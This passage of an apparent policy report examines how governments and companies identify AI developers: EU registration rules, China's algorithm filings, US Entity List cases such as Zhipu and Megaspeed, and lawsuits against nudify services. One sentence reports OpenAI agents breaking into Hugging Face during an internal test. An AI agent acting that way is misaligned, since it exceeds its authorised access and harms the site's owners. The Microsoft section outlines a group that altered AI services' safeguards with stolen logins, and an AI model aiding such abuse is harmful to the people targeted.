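Nobody knows how many developers will have to register. The German initiative appliedAI and its partners questioned 113 European AI start-ups for their *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022). A third of the start-ups expected their systems to count as high-risk, whereas the Commission had assumed 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems would. The true share may be lower than a third, because the start-ups were judging a draft of the law, and those worried about it had more reason to respond.

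A second appliedAI study, published in 2023, assessed 106 business uses of AI. It classified 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as not high-risk, and the other 40 per cent were unclear. The final Act is clearer in places, but if specialists could not classify so many systems, developers with similar products will probably reach different conclusions. Some dangerous omissions from the register could therefore be honest mistakes.

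### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. The Commission's original proposal would have dropped the requirement to register exempt systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union*. Mondaq's *Digital omnibus on AI* reports that the political agreement restored it.

The final law instead shortened the entry for exempt systems. It removed the short summary of why the system is not high-risk and the list of EU countries where it is available, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the text. The entry will still show which exemption the developer claims. But national authorities must ask the developer for its full assessment to see the reasoning, so they can no longer scan the register for implausible justifications.

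The Omnibus also postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement lists the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, but the duty to register is in the fifth. Read literally, that duty took effect in August 2026. However, the first section defines which systems are high-risk, so a developer could reasonably argue that there is nothing to register until that section applies.

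Older systems may stay off the register for much longer. For example, if a program that ranks job applicants is already on sale when the rules begin to apply, they will cover it only after its design changes significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The database will therefore be more useful for finding new products than those already in wide use.

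The same law strengthened the AI Office, which now has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. If a developer's offices are all in California or Hangzhou, officials have no premises to enter, but the Office can still demand information. When the Office finds that a company has broken the rules, it must publish the company's name and the main content of its decision. The public may eventually learn more about particular developers from these decisions than from the database.

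### A database of dummies

A version of the high-risk database was already online in August 2026. The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* calls it the official database, but the page is labelled "POC", presumably for "proof of concept", and the entries strongly suggest that it is a test version.

The European Commission's *Providers* page has 18 entries. One provider is called "High-Risk Provider Test 2 MT", another gives its website as testprovider.com, and a third links to Google's search page. The Commission's *High-risk AI systems* page lists 23 systems. One entry describes the system's input as "TESTING DATA" and another as "ABC", and a medical diagnosis tool appears under employment.

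The entries do not appear to be genuine, but this is an inference because the Commission does not seem to have explained the site's status. A few carry the names of real organisations, so a reader who took the list at face value might think, for example, that Austria's interior ministry had registered an e-learning system as high-risk. For now, the database does not help identify developers.

### China's filing systems

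China's register is older and already in use. Since March 2022, rules on recommendation algorithms have required companies to file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". In practice this covers services through which people can express views to the public or organise, such as forums, short-video apps and live streams.

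A company must file within ten working days of launching such a service. It states the algorithm's type and purpose and submits a security self-assessment. If the papers are complete, the CAC has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display. Rules that took effect in January 2023 extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis", which includes software that generates faces, voices and text.

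In response to chatbots, China introduced a second, more demanding procedure. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require both a security assessment and a filing for services offered to the public with the same power to influence opinion. In practice, developers complete the process before launch. A 2024 technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, the first of which is content that violates "core socialist values". At least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable.

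A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model has a lighter duty. It must register with the local branch of the CAC and show users the model's name and number. An official who finds a troublesome app can therefore see whose model it runs on, which the EU's database does not show.

The public sees only part of each filing. For each algorithm, the CAC publishes the company's name and a short description of how the algorithm works and what it is for. The list of generative AI services gives little more than the name of the model, the company, its province and the date. The security assessments are confidential.

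The first batch of algorithms, published in August 2022, had 30 entries from companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The register has since grown to thousands of entries. The separate list of generative AI services had 117 entries when the CAC first published it in April 2024, 302 at the end of that year and more than 600 by November 2025.

These figures count services, so one company can appear several times. They also include many firms that are not frontier developers, such as the carmaker Li Auto and the tutoring company TAL. The list probably includes most Chinese companies with popular chatbots, but probably few of its entries are relevant to someone looking for the most dangerous models. It does not include estimates of training compute, which could help to narrow the search.

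Chinese authorities use the filing requirement to decide what can stay online. In August 2023, shortly before the generative AI rules took effect, Apple removed about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. During a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the CAC reported action against more than 3,500 AI products. The campaign targeted failure to file as well as face-swapping and voice-cloning tools, so the total does not show how many products were targeted only for failing to file.

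*What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, Carnegie Endowment, 2022) examines the early register. The most informative document was the user manual for companies, which showed what the public entries leave out. Companies had to tell the CAC about the data behind an algorithm, including whether it used biometric information. Outsiders could learn from the manual what Chinese officials want to know, though not how companies answered. It is much harder for outsiders to judge how well the officials understand or check those answers.

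### Models that nobody sells

Both governments look for developers mainly when a product reaches other people. The Chinese measures explicitly exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a model that is excellent at hacking and use it in private without ever having to file with the CAC under these rules.

The European position is less clear. Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that the Act has a structural gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a "provider" is someone who puts a model on the market. The commentary notes that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, were running in an internal test, so it is debatable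 whether the Act's duties applied to them.

Virkkunen has defended the Act by saying that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The guidelines partly support her, because they start the life cycle at the main training run. The rules therefore probably cover a model that its developer intends to sell, and officials can learn of such a model well before release. Her defense is weaker for a model that its developer never intends to sell. The Act's preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but its next sentence repeats the exclusion for research. A court may have to decide which sentence prevails.

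The table applies the rules to four invented systems.

| System | EU notification of models | EU high-risk database | China's generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public chatbot trained with 5 × 10^25 operations | Yes | Only if the developer intends it for a listed use | Yes, if the public in China can use it |
| A program that an employer builds to rank its own job applicants | No | Yes, once the rules apply | No |
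| A frontier model that its developer uses only for AI research | Disputed | No | No |
| A downloaded model, cheaply retrained to write malicious software | Almost certainly not | No | Only if the maker offers it to the public |

The EU's high-risk rules apply when a developer puts a system "into service", which includes using it in-house. An employer that sorts CVs with its own software will therefore have to register it, but a laboratory that keeps a far more capable model for its own research may not have to tell anyone.

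## Naming Chinese AI developers on the US Entity List

A developer in Beijing can ignore New York's register, but it may still want American chips and software. The US government can restrict its access to them by adding it to the Entity List, a public list of foreign organisations. Anyone supplying a listed organisation with American goods, software or technology needs a licence. Because this legal duty falls on suppliers, the restriction does not depend on the developer's cooperation.

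### Getting on the list and off it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, publishes the Entity List. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which organisations go on it. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organisation has acted, is acting or poses a significant risk of acting against American security or foreign policy interests (Federal Register, 2025).

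This standard is much lower than a criminal court's, and it allows the committee to list a firm based on a forecast. Forecasts are a poor basis for punishment, for the reasons given in the first section. Officials would probably reply that a listing is a precaution, but a firm that has just lost its suppliers may still see it as a punishment.

The US government does not have to warn a firm or ask for comments before listing it. In the strictest cases, suppliers need a licence to send the firm any item covered by American export rules, and officials review applications with a "presumption of denial". The rules cover American products and some foreign products that contain enough controlled American parts or depend on certain American technology. A listing does not freeze the firm's money or stop it from selling its own products.

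A listed firm can ask the committee to remove it. The committee adds firms by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so any one department can block a removal.

The committee sometimes removes organisations from the list. In January 2025 it removed three Indian nuclear organisations, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre. It publicly explained that this would make energy cooperation with India easier, in line with a commitment by the two countries' leaders, and did not claim that the organisations had changed their behaviour. A Chinese AI company could change its conduct, but it could do little to improve relations between the United States and China.

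### Zhipu's listing

Zhipu grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM family of language models. Its investors have included Alibaba and Tencent, according to Malay Mail (2025). On 16 January 2025, BIS added Zhipu and nine subsidiaries in five Chinese cities to the Entity List. The entries include addresses. Four of the ten companies had an address in the same Beijing building, and two of those shared a room. A supplier that received an order from an unfamiliar firm at that address would therefore have reason to ask questions.

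The official reason, given in one sentence, is that the companies advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It doesn't mention a weapon, a contract or a military customer. The committee may have had good secret evidence, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

The government listed Sophgo, a Chinese chip company, on the same day. In that case there was public physical evidence, because a chip inside a Huawei AI system matched one Sophgo had ordered. Sophgo could at least dispute the match or explain how the chip got there, while Zhipu had little to answer except the general accusation.

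Zhipu replied that the decision lacked a factual basis. It also said the listing would not significantly affect its business because it had all the core technology it needed (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*). A company would probably tell its customers that a listing would not hurt its business, whether or not that was true.

The claim has some independent support, however. TechCentral (2025) noted that earlier export controls on China as a whole already limited Zhipu's access to the most advanced chips. The listing extended the restrictions to weaker chips, ordinary servers, and American software and technology. At the time, Nvidia could still sell unlisted Chinese firms its H20, a chip it had designed to comply with the China-wide controls. The H20 may therefore have been Zhipu's most important loss.

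The listing also affected Zhipu's fundraising. A separate US rule on foreign investment barred American investors from buying privately held shares in an AI company on the Entity List, so Zhipu excluded them from its Hong Kong share offering in January 2026. It still raised about HK$4.35 billion, according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised it, and planned to spend roughly 70 per cent of the net proceeds on research into general-purpose models. American investors could buy the shares once they were trading publicly.

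Zhipu released its GLM-5 model in February 2026, and Stockopedia's *China's Zhipu AI hits fresh high on new model launch, government push* recorded a share price of HK$396, more than three times the offer price. In July the company changed its English name to Z.AI. Its January 2025 Entity List entry gives "Zhipu AI" and "Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology" as other names. Changing its name does not remove a company from the list, but a supplier that searches only for the new name could miss the entry.

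### What the rankings can show

In September 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was still among the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download. In a comparison that the phone maker Xiaomi cited, it scored 45 on a general index of model ability, just behind Xiaomi's own model at 46.3. GLM-5.3's standing alone doesn't show whether the listing failed.

The ranking does show that the listing did not push Zhipu out of the leading group within 20 months. It cannot show how good Zhipu's models would have been without the listing. Suppose the listing cost a developer a fifth of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and that its computing power normally grows fourfold each year. The delay would be

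12 × ln(1 ÷ 0.8) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 1.9 months.

Companies release models at irregular intervals, so a two-month delay would be almost impossible to see in a ranking. Even losing half its computing power would set this hypothetical developer back by only six months.

Zhipu's accounts are also hard to interpret. Its revenue grew by 151 per cent in 2024, before the listing, and in the first half of 2025 it was 325 per cent higher than a year earlier, at 190.9 million yuan. Growth probably sped up because demand for AI was rising quickly in China, where Zhipu earned about 90 per cent of its revenue. Comparing growth before and after the listing therefore does not show the listing's effect.

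A better method, called difference-in-differences, would compare Zhipu with a similar developer that BIS did not list. DeepSeek is the obvious candidate because it is also a Chinese company that publishes its models and faces the same national chip controls. If the gap between the two companies changed after January 2025, the listing might be the reason.

With one company on each side of the comparison, though, a single clever idea at DeepSeek could outweigh any effect of the listing. Zhipu could also benefit from DeepSeek being unlisted. If DeepSeek makes faster progress because it can buy better equipment and then publishes its methods, Zhipu can use them, and the comparison would understate the harm to Zhipu.

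Chip purchases would be more informative than model scores, but companies seldom publish which chips they bought, how long delivery took or what the chips cost. The stated aim of the listing was also to slow China's military modernisation, and chatbot rankings are very weak evidence of whether the Chinese military received less help.

### Inspur and DeepSeek

The effect of a listing can depend heavily on whether it names a company's subsidiaries. BIS listed Inspur Group, the parent company of a Chinese maker of AI servers, in March 2023, but did not list six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. BIS accused the six subsidiaries of helping to develop supercomputers for the Chinese military. For two years, suppliers could treat them as separate, unlisted companies. With Zhipu, BIS listed the parent and nine subsidiaries together.

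Listing a server maker can also affect developers that no official has identified, because they may buy from it. But officials cannot easily predict which developers the listing will hurt, or whether those developers are dangerous.

DeepSeek is the most prominent omission. The committee approved it for listing in 2025, but Commerce did not publish the decision, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources and carried by The Straits Times. Commerce had also not published approved listings for the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain advanced chips through shell companies in South-east Asia. Reuters could not reach DeepSeek for comment.

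Reuters reported in June 2026, citing sources, that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly explain the delay. By then, the United States had added nobody to the Entity List since October, the longest gap in more than ten years, according to Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

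A company's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it is harmless. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee cleared the company, never considered it, or approved a listing that has not yet been published.

One of the Reuters sources thought the obscure companies mattered more than DeepSeek. This seems right in terms of the information a listing provides. American suppliers have all heard of DeepSeek and can decide for themselves how cautious to be. They may know nothing about a small trading firm that sells restricted chips to Chinese universities, and would learn about it from a listing.

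### Companies, countries and chips

Listed firms can avoid the restrictions in several ways. They can trade through affiliates, and Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that some companies have formed affiliates for this purpose. They can also buy from a reseller that conceals the final customer, or rent computing power abroad, in which case the chips never enter China. Trading through affiliates resembles the way steel production moved to unlisted sister plants under China's energy-saving programme.

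BIS published its Affiliates Rule, also called the 50% Rule, in September 2025 to address the affiliate problem. The rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed firms. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that listed firms' stakes are added together, so the rule would cover a company if one listed firm owned 30 per cent of it and another owned 20 per cent. Because the test is ownership, a listed firm that controls a company through board seats but holds only 40 per cent of its shares would not trigger the rule.

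The United States suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. In return, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), China agreed to suspend its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. China also restricts trade with foreign companies on its own list, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that Beijing extended its suspension of measures against some American companies by two months from 10 November.

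The third kind of control applies to a country or a class of chip, whoever the buyer is. BIS issued a rule of this kind on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

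The table compares the three approaches in some invented transactions.

| Transaction | Listing of named firms | Affiliates Rule, if in force | Control by country and chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American firm sells ordinary business software to Zhipu | Licence needed | Adds nothing | Usually no licence needed |
| It sells the software to an unlisted foreign firm that Zhipu owns by 60 per cent | No licence needed | Licence needed | Usually no licence needed |
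| It sells the software to an independent reseller acting for Zhipu | Licence needed, but the seller may not know | Adds nothing | Usually no licence needed |
| A chip maker ships advanced AI chips to an unlisted, independent developer in China | No licence needed | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| It ships them to a data centre in Brazil that rents significant computing power to the same developer | No licence needed | No licence needed | Licence needed |

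A control on China's access to chips covers DeepSeek without requiring proof of anything about DeepSeek itself, but it would also cover a Chinese company that used the same chips to read X-rays. Listing developers by name spares that company but depends on officials identifying the right ones. The broader control still requires some identification, because the exporter has to find out who uses the data centre and where the user's parent company is based.

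### Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary

The long gap in new listings ended on 23 November 2026, when the Commerce Department moved to list seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. They included Megaspeed, a cloud company that bought Nvidia chips, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary, but not DeepSeek.

Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible breaches of export controls. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list. The official listing came 17 months after that. A listing is supposed to warn suppliers, but the most important one had already stopped selling to Megaspeed. Other suppliers, which had not received a letter from investigators, had to wait for the public warning.

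Resale and rental businesses can also change faster than official lists do. If a list takes two years to add a chip reseller, the company's business may have moved elsewhere by then.

Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* reports that the rule cited a significant risk that the seven companies were diverting chips or would do so, but gave no details of any violation by Apex. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper hostile to the listing, but Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* makes the similar point that a listing does not in itself prove a crime.

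Another of the seven, MSFusion, denied any ownership link to Megaspeed. If that is true, the Affiliates Rule would not have applied to it through Megaspeed, and the government could restrict it only by naming it. Listing Apex also does not restrict Alibaba under the Affiliates Rule, because the rule extends restrictions only from owners to the companies they own.

Alibaba has promised to use "all legal avenues". In October 2026 a federal judge ruled in its favour in a dispute over a different list, on which the Pentagon names companies that it believes help the Chinese military, and blocked certain restrictions. The ruling does not show that the case against Apex is weak, but it does show that the government may eventually have to justify a secret file to a judge.

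### Is naming a company worth it?

Supporters of listings can argue that they are precise, because the government can restrict one laboratory without cutting off every university in the same country. The government can also reverse a listing, which in principle gives the laboratory a reason to behave better. When BIS announced the Zhipu listing and the Indian removals, Alan Estevez, who then ran the bureau, called the list "a powerful tool that can be used to shape behavior" (Bureau of Industry and Security).

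Zhipu's case gives this argument little support. A company can only change the behaviour that led to its listing if it knows what that behaviour was, and one sentence about military modernisation gives little guidance. The committee could help by stating what a firm had to do to get off the list, such as ending a particular contract. Officials might sometimes have to withhold the details to protect a source, but it is hard to believe they always would.

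Critics also argue that listings encourage Chinese companies to do without American technology. Alibaba is counting on its own chips to soften the effects of the latest American restrictions. However, national chip controls create the same incentive for every Chinese developer, so listing particular firms probably accounts for only a small part of the push towards self-reliance.

The effect on safety cooperation is easier to attribute to the listing itself. In May 2024 Zhipu was the only mainland Chinese company among the 16 that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises made at a summit in Seoul. Eight months later the United States listed it. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted damage to international cooperation and business confidence. American researchers can still talk to Zhipu and send it published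 work. But an American laboratory would normally need a licence to share unpublished technology that would help Zhipu protect its models from theft, and officials would start from a presumption of denial.

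## Finding the makers of AI tools built for abuse

"Nudify" services use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The people behind them mostly try not to have a business address, whereas BIS could publish Zhipu's when it listed the company. A search for large data centres will not find these people, because their tools need very little computing power.

The makers of these tools still have to sell them, and a paid service needs a web address, a way to take money and a supply of customers. It usually gets these from established companies that keep records. Three lawsuits from 2024 and 2025 show whom such records can help identify. All three were against people who adapted AI tools, sold access to them or ran websites that used them, rather than the company that trained the original model.

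### Suing people without knowing their names

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten people in a federal court in Virginia without being able to name them. American courts allow this if the plaintiff calls the defendants "John Does" and supplies the names later. Meanwhile, the plaintiff can ask the court to order web hosts, payment firms and others to disclose what they know about a customer.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes a group the company calls Storm-2139. Its members used customers' exposed login details to get into AI services, including a Microsoft service that sells access to OpenAI's models. They altered what the services would produce and resold access to buyers, who often used it to make sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft divided the members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and sold them; and users.

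The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on, which required knowing the site's address but not its owner. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, Microsoft monitored the group's channels and saw members guess at who the John Does were. One anonymous post claimed that a member had leaked a real first name on two programming sites, and another linked to a professional profile with the same name. Suspected members also emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members, and some people posted the lawyers' personal details online.

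In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

In the earlier calculations of the value of information, officials learned something first and then acted. Here the action produced much of the information, but it also warned every suspect. This probably works best against a group whose members distrust each other, since a lone operator has no colleagues to inform on him. The tips also need checking, because someone who blames a colleague has a motive to lie and anybody can create a profile under another person's name. Microsoft does not explain which evidence established each suspect's identity.

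Microsoft called the case a powerful deterrent, citing the group's alarmed reaction, but gave no figures for stolen access before and after the seizure. It was preparing criminal referrals and reported no arrests. A judgment from a court in Virginia will be hard to enforce against someone in Iran. Describing its wider work against cybercrime, Microsoft says disruption is "often continuous, not one-and-done", because the criminals adapt.

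### Sixteen websites in San Francisco

Victims of fake nudes can rarely trace the tool that made the images. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024), deputy city attorney Yvonne Meré explained that the images carry no mark linking them to a website. A girl whose classmates are sharing such an image could sue them, but she wouldn't know which website's operator to sue.

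San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, started from the websites instead. In August 2024 he sued the operators of 16 of the most popular ones, which together had received more than 200 million visits in six months. His *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024) named one person in Estonia and five companies registered in the United States, the United Kingdom and Estonia. It listed five other owners only as "Does", a placeholder for defendants whose names are unknown.

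The complaint also lists the ordinary companies that the sites relied on. Customers could sign in to some of the sites with a Google, Discord or X account, and the city believed they could buy credits through services such as PayPal and Apple Pay, or with cryptocurrency. Payment companies normally know who receives the money, so they are a natural place to look for a site's owner, but cryptocurrency makes the search harder.

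By March 2025, the San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) had named four more people, living in Spain, Illinois and China, and covered 22 websites. The city alleged that seven of these belonged to a Florida company that the first complaint had connected with only one. It made the claim about the other six "on information and belief", meaning that it had reason to think the claim was true but did not know directly. Two of the Estonian companies shared a registered address and a contact address.

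*City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2025) credits some domain registrars and registries, which sell and administer web addresses, with helping to take sites down. It does not identify the records that revealed the owners.

The same announcement reported the first settlement. Briver, a company registered in New Mexico, agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a website again. Its two sites had received about 5.5 million visits in the first half of 2024, so the penalty was just under two cents per visit in that period. The two sites made up an eighth of the websites in the original suit but received less than 3 per cent of the visits, so counting closed websites can exaggerate how many users a lawsuit has affected.

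In *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, Mantzarlis (2026) interviewed Chiu for Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. By February 2026 the city had served legal papers on eight defendants and settled with two. It expected default judgments, which a court can grant when a defendant does not respond, against at least three companies in Britain and Estonia. It was still trying to serve the defendant in China.

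Eleven of the original sites had shut down, "at least in California". An operator can block Californians and keep operating everywhere else, and a person who finds one site closed can look for another. The number of closures does not measure how many people looked for another site.

### The company behind CrushAI

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had an advantage over San Francisco because the operator it was looking for was one of its advertisers. The operator ran CrushAI, also called Crushmate, a family of nudify apps and websites. 404 Media reported in January 2025 that one of the sites got 90 per cent of its traffic from adverts on Meta's platforms. Meta removed the adverts for three of CrushAI's web addresses after Mantzarlis reported them, but about 230 copies of adverts for a fourth address stayed up.

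According to The Next Web (2026), the advertiser used at least 135 Facebook pages, and Meta had been acting against it since 2023. Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025) announced a lawsuit in Hong Kong against Joy Timeline HK Limited, which Meta considers the company behind the apps. Meta sought an order to stop the company advertising on its platforms and US$289,200 to cover investigating and removing the adverts. Meta had counted more than 87,000 adverts by February 2025, so the claim comes to about $3.30 each.

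Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) explains how an outsider could trace the operators from public records. Bellingcat, a non-profit group of investigators, went through these steps:

1. It found at least 23 web addresses containing the name Crushmate. Those sites and others shared a Google Analytics tag, a code that a site's owner uses to count visitors.
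2. Nearly all the registration records hid the owner's name. One did not, and it gave Joy Timeline. The same company had openly registered 158 addresses, including 28 more for sites that looked almost identical.
3. Hong Kong's company register listed Joy Timeline's director and its two shareholders.
4. Apple's App Store listed a second Hong Kong company, Soul friendship, as the app's developer. EU law makes Apple verify and display the contact details of traders there, so the Dutch version of the store also gave the company's address. Joy Timeline had used the same one.
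5. A third company, in Wuhan, had applied for an American trademark on the name. To prove that the product was on sale, it submitted a screenshot of a payment account with 4,563 successful payments. At $9.99 each, these come to about $45,600.

These links vary in strength. The shared address belongs to a firm that provides registered offices to other companies, so on its own it is weak evidence. The ownership records are better evidence, because the same two people own both Hong Kong companies, each holding 90 per cent of one and 10 per cent of the other. The connection to Wuhan is weaker, because a company can sometimes submit another firm's material if it has a licence, a trademark lawyer told Bellingcat.

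Meta's lawsuit named only Joy Timeline, though Meta told Bellingcat that it was looking into the other two. Joy Timeline and Soul friendship had each issued shares worth HK$100, or about US$13. Share capital doesn't show how much money a company has, but Meta may recover very little even if it wins, and the owners could set up another such company cheaply.

By the middle of June 2025, all the CrushAI sites that Bellingcat knew of were offline or showed a maintenance notice. Someone replying from a support address claimed that the team had disbanded months before the Take It Down Act, a new American law against distributing fake intimate images. That claim is hard to reconcile with a report in The Washington Times (2025) that Mantzarlis found a dozen CrushAI adverts still running when Meta announced its lawsuit. The press reports, the new law and the lawsuit all came within six months, so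 it is hard to tell which led the business to close. The Hong Kong court does not appear to have published a judgment.

### What happened to the adverts

Other services kept advertising. Indicator and the American Sunlight Project, a research group, counted 4,215 adverts for 15 nudify services on Meta's platforms in the three months after the lawsuit. In a 2026 audit, Indicator found at least 11,000 since the start of the year.

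Meta's count of 87,000 covered one advertiser over a longer period and could use the company's own records, whereas the researchers counted only what they could find from outside, so these figures don't show a fall. The two later totals cover different lengths of time, so they don't prove a rise either.

At least 5,909 of the adverts in the 2026 audit, more than half the sample, promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. The problem was evidently how Meta responded to those reports.

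Meta began sharing the web addresses of nudify services with other technology companies in March 2025 and had shared more than 3,800 by June. It also broke up four networks of accounts that were trying to run adverts for these services.

Even perfect enforcement would affect some services much more than others. CrushAI relied on Meta for most of its visitors, so losing its adverts could have ruined it. But Indicator found that the services advertising on Meta were typically small, with tens of thousands of visits a month. The most popular services often got their customers from adult websites, and many of those customers came back.

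Advertising records also help less than they should in tracing operators. EU law requires Meta to disclose who benefits from an advert, but Indicator and the American Sunlight Project found that advertisers could easily enter false or nonsensical names. The disclosures for Singapore and Taiwan were more accurate. Bellingcat had more success tracing operators through Apple's listings because Apple had to verify the details.

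### Makers and the services they depend on

In July 2026 Chiu sent legal demands to Apple and Google. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reports that he wanted them to remove eight apps from Apple's store and five from Google's, and to stop handling payments for those apps. The Indian Express' *AI ‘nudify’ apps spark legal action against Apple, Google in US* reports that Google said it had suspended all five, while Apple said it had removed three and told the developers of four others to fix violations or face removal.

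Eight of the 13 apps were therefore gone within days, without the city having to find out who built them. The suit against website operators took 18 months to close 11 sites. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of sending letters over suing, since each store can delete an app at will and no single company controls the web.

The companies also had a legal reason to act quickly. California penalises anyone who knowingly helps to create such images, and a 2025 law lets victims sue third parties that facilitate them. Because the penalties depend on knowledge, it mattered that Chiu's letters stressed Apple and Google had been on notice for almost a year. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, had published reports on the apps in January and April. After the second, Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) reported that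 searching for "nudify" in either store still led to such apps. The companies seem to have responded faster to a letter from a public lawyer who could seek penalties than to publicity.

Thirteen apps are also only part of the market. According to The Indian Express, the Tech Transparency Project had reported dozens of such apps in the two stores. Some look like ordinary face-swapping apps, and Mantzarlis has pointed out that developers show the stores the face-swapping features and advertise the nudifying ones on social media. An Apple reviewer who sees only the store listing may have no grounds to reject the app, so it would help if Meta shared the adverts with Apple.

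The services that an operator depends on differ in what they know and in what they can cut off:

| Service | What it may know about the operator | What it can cut off | How the operator may respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | Company name, contact details, where the earnings go | Downloads and payments inside the app | Open a new developer account or move to a website |
| Payment firm | Account holder, bank account, sales | Card and wallet payments | Sell through dealers or take cryptocurrency |
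| Web host or domain registrar | Billing and registration details, often hidden from the public | The website | Move to a new address or a foreign host |
| Advertising platform | Accounts, payments, other adverts from the same source | New customers from adverts | Use new accounts or referrals from adult sites |
| Search engine | Usually little beyond the site itself | Visitors who search for the service | Rely on direct links and returning customers |

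Pressuring these companies is fast, but it leaves the maker free to start again. An injunction against the maker lasts longer. Briver's owners would break a court order if they opened a similar website under another name, but someone would have to notice that it was theirs.

Cutting off a service can also make its maker harder to find if the company closes the account and later deletes the records. An authority that asks a store to remove an app should also ask it to preserve the developer's details.

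An app store can also remove a lawful photo editor by mistake, and its developer gets no court hearing beforehand. Lawsuits against makers may be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reports that legal experts expect wider challenges on those grounds.

### When the model's maker did not intend the abuse

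In its complaints, San Francisco traces the websites back to open image models, which anyone can download and train further. Most people who do this have no interest in abuse, but others have trained the models on pornography and, according to the City Attorney, on images of child sexual abuse, until the models could produce convincing nudes of real people. The city sued the websites but none of the companies that made the original models.

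Those companies are easy to identify because they publish models under their own names. Deciding what to ask of them is much harder. Microsoft can close a stolen account, but the maker of an open model cannot recall copies from other people's computers. An injunction against the maker would not remove the older releases and abusive adaptations that, according to the complaints, stay in circulation even when a new release has added safeguards.

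There is still a case for holding the maker responsible, because it chose the training data and the release date and could have tested how easily someone might turn the model to this use. The maker may also be the only party victims can find with the money to compensate them. The opposing argument, like the knife argument from the expert survey in the first section, is that the model has many lawful uses and someone unconnected to the maker trained it for abuse.

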